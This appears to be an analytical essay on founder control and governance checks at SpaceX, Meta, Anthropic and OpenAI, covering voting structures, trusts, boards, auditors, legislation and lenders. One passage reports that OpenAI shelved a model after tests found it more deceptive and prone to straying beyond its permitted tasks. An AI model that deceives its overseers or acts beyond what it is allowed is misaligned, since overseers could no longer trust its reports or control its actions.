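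Securities class actions are especially relevant to overconfidence because they can succeed against an executive who sincerely believed a forecast but was reckless about checking it. CEOs seem to become more moderate after such suits. SpaceX still has a legal duty not to mislead investors, but few investors will find it worth enforcing.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). One such suit, over users' privacy at Meta, ended in a $190 million settlement, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Under the Texas rules that apply to SpaceX, shareholders would need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to bring a suit. They would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. That excludes honest mistakes, but courts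 elsewhere seldom punish those either, so the Texas rules mostly weaken protection against self-dealing.

Some of the restrictions may not last. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* were certain someone would challenge them in court, and thought the company might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. But a federal district court has upheld a similar 3% threshold at another Texas company.

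### Takeovers, share prices and money

A hostile bidder who bought every share the founders don't own would have less than 18% of the votes at SpaceX, less than 39% at Meta and about 47% at Alphabet. Such a bid could succeed only at Alphabet, and only if one founder joined it.

Shareholders of all three companies can still sell their shares. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) reported that SpaceX's shares fell 11% after its first results as a listed company. A lower share price reduces the founder's wealth, makes it harder to pay staff in shares and raises the cost of new funds. But these effects don't stop a founder who thinks the market is wrong and has enough cash.

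SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026. In the previous three months its capital spending was about $15 billion more than its adjusted EBITDA, a rough measure of what the business earns before investment. At that rate the money would last about a year and a half. SpaceX expects revenue to grow very quickly, in which case Musk may not need to raise more. Otherwise, lenders and new shareholders will be able to refuse him funding, though SpaceX could have spent the $100 billion by then.

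### What Meta's investors won in 2022

Meta's investors have shown that selling shares and complaining can sometimes change a company's plans even when shareholders lack the votes to force a change. In 2022 Meta was spending heavily on the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for virtual worlds entered through headsets. That October, the investment firm Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, published an open letter asking the company to cut staff costs by a fifth, reduce capital spending from $30 billion a year to $25 billion and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion. Two days later Meta forecast higher costs for 2023, and its shares then fell by about a quarter in a day. In November it laid off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. Zuckerberg called 2023 a "year of efficiency" and made further cuts.

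The investors could not have outvoted Zuckerberg, but they may have persuaded him to make cuts, or he may have worried about employees whose shares had lost much of their value. Meta's revenue was also falling, which might have led to cuts anyway.

Investor pressure made Meta leaner but did little to curb spending on Reality Labs, the founder's long-term project and the one investors disliked most. The division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, accounted for 18% of Meta's $117.7 billion in costs and expenses in 2025, or about $21 billion. That was four times the limit Altimeter had proposed.

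These events don't show that Zuckerberg was overconfident. He explained the layoffs by saying that he had expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last and had hired for it. Many technology companies did the same. Nobody knew in 2022 how many people would eventually want headsets. Meta had disclosed its metaverse division's losses, and its advertising business could pay for them. Investors could reasonably object that costs were rising while revenue fell, but they, like Zuckerberg, were weighing a known cost against an unknown return.

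Meta's spending on AI is now far larger than the spending that caused that dispute. In January 2026 the company forecast capital spending of $115 to $135 billion for the year as it built AI data centres, compared with about $32 billion in 2022 and an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025. Meta may therefore need more outside money than it did in 2022, which would give lenders some of the influence that shareholders lack.

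### The argument over Musk's control

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets companies be patient. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, observes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar voting power to fund bets that took a decade to pay off, but that many other founders entrenched failure. Meta's board likewise argues that the company's share structure lets it focus on the long term. Supporters can pick out the successes now that the results are known, but investors must decide whether to give a founder control before they know which bets will pay off.

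Chatman (2026), in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, argues instead from consent. SpaceX disclosed its rules, Texas law allows them, and investors who disliked them could refuse to buy or offer less. On this view the terms should generally stand, even if investors give up rights that shareholders elsewhere take for granted. Chatman concedes that investors don't always have a real choice. Index funds buy whatever is in the index, so a pension fund may end up owning SpaceX while objecting to its terms.

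Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, accept for the sake of argument that Musk is the best person to run the company. They still see four problems:

1. Musk could take an unfair share of what SpaceX earns. Its charter lets him keep business opportunities for himself, and he could arrange deals between SpaceX and his other companies on terms that favour him.
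2. He is 54 and may not be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he dies or loses his abilities, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus doesn't name.
3. He could sell most of his shares and keep control, which would leave him with less reason to care about the company's value.
4. He has promised no particular amount of time to SpaceX, although its shareholders can't remove him. At Tesla, his car company, he spent months largely occupied with buying Twitter and later with a government post.

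The first and third are agency problems and would matter little if Musk's only fault were honest optimism. The second applies to any kind of bad leadership, including overconfidence that grows with success. The fourth could be an agency problem or overconfidence, because someone who runs several companies may sincerely overestimate how well he can do it.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's starting assumption leaves out the possibility that an overconfident founder is the best available leader but wrong about a particular project. Shareholders might want to keep such a founder in charge for decades but stop one acquisition, and SpaceX's rules don't let them do both. Musk's colleagues, customers and lenders may still talk him out of things, but none of them can overrule him on the shareholders' behalf.

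### Harm to people who never bought shares

Chatman's argument from consent applies only to investors. People injured by an AI system may never have owned shares, in which case they didn't accept the founder's terms or get a discount in return. Meta's votes suggest that restoring shareholders' power wouldn't protect these people.

| Proposal at Meta's 2026 meeting | Support without Zuckerberg's shares |
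|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 85.2% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection risks of AI chatbots | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 11.1% |

Three of the ten shareholder proposals would have passed without Zuckerberg's votes, all of them about shareholders' own rights. Some investors may have opposed the other seven because they thought the requested reports would be useless or because Meta already had policies in those areas. Even so, outside shareholders wanted more power over the company but mostly did not want to use it on the issues those seven raised.

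Shareholders do care about harm to outsiders when the company has to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Meta (2026) warned investors in April that trials over young people's use of its products might lead to a material loss. Legal costs can be large enough to get shareholders' attention. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2025 summary* lists a $9.89 billion legal charge in Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026. A proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* used the same reasoning, arguing that better oversight of AI would make harm less likely and reduce what Alphabet might later have to pay to remedy it.

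An invented example shows how much depends on that payment. Suppose a company can release an AI model now or spend three more months testing it. Releasing now earns an extra $500 million but carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm to outsiders. Testing would prevent the accident. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the extra earnings, so society would be better off if the company waited. An overconfident CEO puts the chance of an accident at 0.1%, while the board correctly puts it at 1%.

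| Share of the harm the company would pay for | Expected cost, as the CEO sees it | Expected cost, as the board sees it | What a board acting for shareholders does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | $200 million | Releases now |
| 80% | $80 million | $800 million | Waits |

The CEO wants to release the model in both cases. If the company would pay for 80% of the harm, an independent board corrects the CEO's mistake and protects the public. If the company would pay for only 20%, the board corrects the mistake but still releases the model, because shareholders come out $300 million ahead. Shareholders gain from an early release whenever B > pλH, where B is the benefit of releasing early, p is the chance of an accident, H is the harm and λ is the share of the harm that the company pays for. Independent directors can improve the estimate of p, but raising λ is mostly up to courts and legislators,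 and even they can't make a company pay more than it has.

Insurers can also price such risks before anything goes wrong by charging careless companies more. But SpaceX said in its prospectus that it carries less insurance than many companies, and in some cases none. Its limits on lawsuits cover disputes with shareholders, so members of the public injured by its products can still sue.

Investors may even push for speed. If rivals are releasing new models every few weeks, shareholders can see a delay that makes the public safer as lost revenue. In August 2026, Musk told shareholders that he expected the next two versions of Grok, xAI's model, within about a month, and that the pace would then increase. Stronger shareholder checks might have slowed or sped up that schedule, depending on how much investors thought a delay would cost them.

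Founder control could therefore protect outsiders in some cases. A founder who worried about an accident could hold back a model for a year, and no activist fund could force its release. The same voting control would also protect a founder who sincerely but wrongly believed the model was safe.

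## Partial substitutes: Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation and outside auditors

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to protect their leaders from investors' demands without leaving one person in charge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November 2026, lets a trust elect most of its directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a non-profit foundation appoints all the directors. Several AI developers have also promised to hire outside auditors, and legislators are adding their own checks.

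To restrain an overconfident chief executive as a shareholder vote might, the people overseeing the CEO need independence, information the CEO hasn't filtered, and the power to stop a decision or dismiss the CEO. The best evidence that they can restrain the CEO would be a record of using that power, and so far there is very little.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation | OpenAI's safety committee |
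|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the CEO | Trustees have no financial stake, but the founders helped choose the first ones | Many of its directors also sit on the company's board | Its chair sits only on the foundation's board |
| Information | Advance notice of certain actions | Whatever its directors learn on the company's board | Probably relies on OpenAI's own assessments |
| Power | Elects and removes four of seven directors | Appoints and removes every director | Can halt the release of a model |
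| Record | Has appointed directors, with no known dismissal | Its board dismissed the CEO in 2023, for four days | No known halt |

### Five kinds of share at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, lists five classes of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
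| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic has only one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of general votes however many other shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each co-founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. The seven co-founders therefore owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and the wedge between their votes and their ownership was at least 40 percentage points. That is slightly wider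 than Musk's at SpaceX and narrower than Zuckerberg's at Meta.

Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do, they will own about 2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the votes. A gap this wide between ownership and control is a bigger worry if the founders are selfish than if they are honestly mistaken.

### Agreement among seven founders

Musk and Zuckerberg each cast their controlling votes alone, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, needs three of his six co-founders to agree with him for the Class F share to be voted as he wants. One of the six is his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the others as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

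If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same way as the Class A votes, and ordinary shareholders decide the result. This is unlikely to happen often while all seven founders take part, because seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. A deadlock would require a founder to abstain, or one to leave and the other six to split evenly.

The arrangement restrains the CEO less if the other founders are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose he favours a merger that would lose money, and each of the other six has a 30% chance of wrongly supporting it. If they judge it separately, there is a 26% chance that at least three will side with him, which is enough for him to get his way. If each has a 60% chance of supporting it, the figure rises to 82%. The general formula is Σ C(6, k) qᵏ(1 − q)⁶⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 3 to 6, where q is each co-founder's chance of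 wrongly supporting the merger.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, by Reuters journalists, describes the founders as a tight-knit crew. People who started a company together probably share many of its basic assumptions, so q may be high on the questions that matter most. But they also know the business and the CEO far better than an ordinary shareholder does, so they are better placed to notice when he is wrong about something narrower, such as the price of an acquisition.

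The founders can use the Class F share only in matters that come before shareholders, such as the election of three directors, and not to decide whether to release a model. The share also becomes a weaker check on any one person as founders leave. It lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, so the group can shrink to three, and any two of them can then control the share. If those two were the Amodeis, who are brother and sister, they would decide every general vote.

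*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that the founders may choose to give up control ten years after the listing. Investors can't rely on this as they could on a sunset clause, because it is optional.

### Who could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

Anthropic's board supervises the CEO, Amodei, and could dismiss him, as at most companies. The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, so those four could remove him without the support of any director the founders chose. He has much less protection from dismissal than Musk has at SpaceX.

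In October 2026, however, one of the trust's four seats on the board was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), traces the vacancy to Jay Kreps's resignation in May. The trust's remaining directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors held only three of the six votes, so they would have needed Razavi's support to dismiss the CEO. Before the listing, the company's charter also let the CEO break ties on the board, except where he had a conflict of interest.

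The trust can fill the empty seat, but Anthropic's employees may get to vote on its choice. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that position, or its decision to remove the director without alleging misconduct. If the committee does so, employees vote on the matter. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the committee. Nasdaq would normally require the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over its board makes it a controlled company.

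The designated seat could decide who controls the board. Suppose the trust wants to replace the designated director with someone who would vote to dismiss the CEO, but the employees vote to keep the current director. If the current director sides with the founders' three directors, they have four of the seven votes. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

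So the CEO could lose his job if the trust acted and the staff accepted it, or if the trust's directors won over one of the founders' directors. But the trust would find it hard to act against a CEO who had persuaded the people around him.

### The trustees and what they know

The trust has five seats, and one was also empty in October. Lichtenberg names the four trustees as Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs had just joined when Kahn (2026) predicted, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that the listing would put more pressure on the company's unusual structure.

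Anthropic designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company. Unlike directors who own its shares, they lose no money if they slow it down. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the CEO can't replace a trustee who objects to his plans. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. They may have picked people inclined to trust them, who may in turn choose similar successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

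The trustees' expertise may also limit what they can do. Anthropic intended the trust to include people who know about AI safety, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a good-governance body than a safety body. Trustees with governance experience might recognise a CEO who has stopped listening, yet struggle to tell whether a particular model is dangerous. Kolasinski and Li found a similar pattern on ordinary boards, which seemed better at recognising overconfident CEOs than at identifying those CEOs' bad deals.

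Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company must notify the trustees in advance of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to object, but it doesn't show whether the CEO has judged the risks correctly.

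For that, they need evidence from people who don't depend on the CEO's approval. The board has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. If safety staff can speak to the committee without going through the CEO, the committee could give the trust a separate view of a model's risks. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic accepts having outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take the other steps in a plan to pace AI development only if the rest of the industry did too.

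It is unclear how much power the trustees have over a particular decision. Shortly before the prospectus came out, a Wall Street Journal article, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), reported that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Popular AI says that, under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. But replacing directors takes time, and a company can release a model in a day. Frazier found nothing in the prospectus that clearly gave the board the final say over releasing a powerful and potentially dangerous model.

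Shareholders would find it hard to abolish the trust. After the founders' control ends, abolishing it would take a vote of 85% of ordinary shareholders, or the trust's own decision with the board's approval. Before the listing, large enough majorities of several classes of shareholder could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

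The trust has appointed directors, including Narasimhan in April 2026, but it is not known to have removed one or stopped a decision. It also left a board seat empty for at least five months. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. His answer may have reassured investors, but it suggests that the trust is a weak check on the CEO.

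### Counting other people's losses

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must consider people outside the company as well as shareholders. This could change the decision in the earlier example, where releasing an AI model early earned an extra $500 million but carried a 1% chance of an accident causing $100 billion of harm. A board acting for shareholders chose the early release when the company would pay for only 20% of that harm.

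Let w be the weight that directors give to each dollar of harm the company wouldn't pay for. They release the model early whenever

B > pH[λ + w(1 − λ)]

where, as before, B is the benefit, p the chance of an accident, H the harm and λ the company's share of it. With these numbers, the directors wait if w is more than 0.375. They don't have to value outsiders' losses as highly as shareholders' for the duty to make a difference.

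But suppose the directors accept the overconfident CEO's estimate that the chance of an accident is 0.1%. The total expected harm is then only $100 million, and they release the model even if they count all of it. A public benefit duty can widen the range of losses that directors consider, but it doesn't correct the estimate of how likely those losses are. Directors still need their own information to do that.

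The duty also protects directors more than it constrains them. As 凤凰网 explains, it shields them from investor lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit. But directors who sincerely see little danger will usually think they have already struck the right balance.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI provides the only real test of whether a body with a public mission can remove the chief executive of a leading AI developer. On 17 November 2023, its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

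The board had the legal power to do this, and Altman didn't control enough votes to replace the directors. Its weakness was information, as the directors believed Altman wasn't telling them enough. The board also depended on researchers and investors, who had no formal vote, because it couldn't order the researchers to stay at OpenAI or the investors to keep funding it.

The episode is less useful as evidence about overconfidence. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, though people still dispute what happened. A CEO may keep things from directors out of self-interest or overconfidence, and the public record doesn't settle whether Altman did either.

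Altman's return also doesn't prove that the board was right and the staff wrong. Employees work with a CEO every day and may judge him better than part-time directors can. But employees who own shares, like investors, stand to lose money if the company falls apart. Their loyalty shows that they thought they were better off with Altman, but not whether he was taking too much risk with other people's safety.

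A legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) argues that OpenAI's directors hurt both the investors and the mission they were trying to protect. Altman stayed, while the directors who cared about safety left, as did leading researchers who shared their concerns. If that is right, a failed dismissal can leave a CEO with fewer critics. Before removing a popular CEO, directors therefore need to know whether the staff will accept a successor, which is difficult to find out without warning the CEO.

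Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in such disputes. A month before the prospectus, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans for a class of employee shares that would break ties on some corporate issues. A vote might resolve a conflict without mass resignations, and the trust would learn how the staff felt before the company broke apart. But the vote would also give the CEO's employees some influence over who supervises him.

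### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. This gives it more formal power than Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, so the CEO can't simply abandon it.

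Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If that board failed to restrain an overconfident CEO, they would have to recognise their own mistake and vote themselves out. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both jobs "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation itself also has money at stake. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall would cost the foundation $26 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work.

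The scholar in the Fortune interview thinks OpenAI's directors are hardly more constrained now than they were in 2023. Directors with that much freedom can act against a CEO, but they can also make a mistake that nobody corrects. The state's attorney general could intervene if they broke the agreement, but probably not if they misjudged a model.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can hear what the CEO tells the company's directors without sharing their responsibility for the company's profits.

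OpenAI's ordinary release process leaves the decision with management. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the CEO or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision, but if it is slow or doesn't learn about a problem in time, the release goes ahead. If every release required the committee's signature, the CEO would have to convince it first.

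The committee also needs to know when its own judgement should differ from management's. If it sees only the advisory group's report, it can catch a CEO who ignores the group's advice, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the CEO and the group both made. Outsiders have few ways to find out how well this works because, as Aprill points out, OpenAI doesn't have to make much of its governance public.

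### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

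It isn't clear who gave the final order, but the evidence suggests that management did. Jain works for the company, and under its framework the decision belonged to Altman or the person he designated. The explanation was also based on the company's own standards. The committee's distinctive power is to stop a model that meets those standards, and there is no public sign that the committee used that power here.

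The decision still counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI gave up a release in a highly competitive market because of its own test results, and it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Setting standards before the results come in should also help an overconfident CEO, because at that point the CEO hasn't yet committed to releasing the model. In Tetlock's experiments, people thought more flexibly when they expected to answer for a decision they hadn't yet made.

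But a check on the CEO matters most when the CEO wants to go ahead. If Altman agreed with the testers, the episode shows that OpenAI's management can restrain itself, but it is little evidence of whether anyone else could have restrained it. A stronger test would be a case in which the committee stopped a model that the CEO wanted to release.

### Auditors and safety teams

SpaceX and Meta have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, so outside checks could make more difference there. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The promises implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as voluntary.

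| Check | What it can compel | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires its approval | Six companies have promised to hire one |
| Internal safety team | Nothing, unless the CEO or board gives it a veto | Six companies have promised to form one |
| California's law on advanced AI | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | In force |
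| Federal bills | A halt to the release of a dangerous model | Not yet law |
| Lenders | Repayment and compliance with the terms of a loan | Depends on how much the company borrows |

Internal safety teams have the best access to information, since they can test a model before anyone outside sees it. But they work for the CEO, who can overrule or reassign them. The teams would be a stronger check if they reported directly to independent directors.

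Even an outside auditor has a reason to please the CEO if the CEO chooses the auditor and can decline to renew its contract. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to reduce this conflict of interest among financial auditors. The act's audit rules may explain some of its apparent effect on overconfident CEOs, which is a reason to take AI auditors seriously, but the accord, unlike those rules, is voluntary.

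The companies' deadline for minimum standards on internal controls is 31 January 2027, a month after they are supposed to have hired their auditors. An auditor can verify that a company did what it promised, but without a common standard it can't easily tell investors or the public whether those promises were good enough. A company could write a modest safety plan, follow it exactly and pass the audit.

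Even a critical audit wouldn't stop a release by itself, but it would give directors, lenders, customers and journalists evidence that the CEO didn't control. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people with formal power over the board could act on that evidence. At SpaceX, Musk could ignore the report, although publishing it could embarrass him and make customers more careful.

### State law and the federal bills

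California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, binds developers whether or not they have signed an accord. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they can't punish certain employees who warn of serious dangers. This last protection may matter most under an overconfident CEO, because it lets information leave the company without the CEO's approval. But the law doesn't let the state block a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the company in the example above earns $500 million by releasing its model early.

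Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before companies release advanced models. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

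That liability would raise λ, the company's share of the harm, giving directors more reason to wait. It wouldn't help if the directors shared the CEO's view that an accident was very unlikely, but the government evaluators could give them a second opinion. The power to block a model would work even if nobody at the company changed their mind.

A regulator with that power would also make mistakes. Extending the earlier rule for boards, let g be the share of proposed releases that are good, G the gain from a good one and L the loss from a bad one. A regulator who judges each release correctly with probability p does more good than harm if

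p > gG / [gG + (1 − g)L]

If 95% of releases are good and a bad one does as much harm as a good one brings benefit, a regulator has to be right more than 95% of the time to improve on allowing every release. If a bad release does ten times as much harm, being right about two-thirds of the time is enough. So the case for government approval is strongest for the few models that could cause very large losses, and much weaker for routine updates.

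None of the three proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and a company could release several generations of models in that time.

### Lenders

Lenders tend to be more cautious than shareholders, because they share the losses if a bet fails but earn only the agreed interest if it succeeds. Suppose a lender could put $10 billion into an AI data centre for a year at 8% interest, with a 10% chance that the borrower fails and repays only half the original sum. The lender would get back $10.22 billion on average, while a safe investment at 4% would return $10.4 billion. The lender would refuse the loan or ask for a higher rate, even if the borrower's CEO was certain of success.

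A lender that also sells equipment to the borrower has different incentives. If the loan led to a sale with $1 billion of profit, the same lender would come out well ahead. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes such an arrangement at Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. In November 2026, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. A company in that position will want to know that Anthropic can repay, but it also profits when Anthropic expands.

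Google has similarly mixed interests. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, which left Anthropic able to request another $10 billion in financing from Google, down from $20 billion. That financing comes with conditions, so Google could refuse some of it. But Google also develops its own AI models, and it might refuse for reasons that have little to do with whether Anthropic's CEO was overconfident.

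For now, Anthropic doesn't depend heavily on lenders. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, and Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. In Malmendier and Tate's model, an overconfident CEO is most likely to make a bad investment in this situation. But Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, more than three times the two sums combined. If its revenue falls short, it will have to persuade someone to pay the difference.

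Until then, lenders have little reason to worry about harm to outsiders. In the earlier example, an accident caused $100 billion of harm, and the company paid $20 billion of it. Anthropic's existing cash and new funds total $248 billion, more than ten times that payment, so a lender could expect to be repaid even after the accident.
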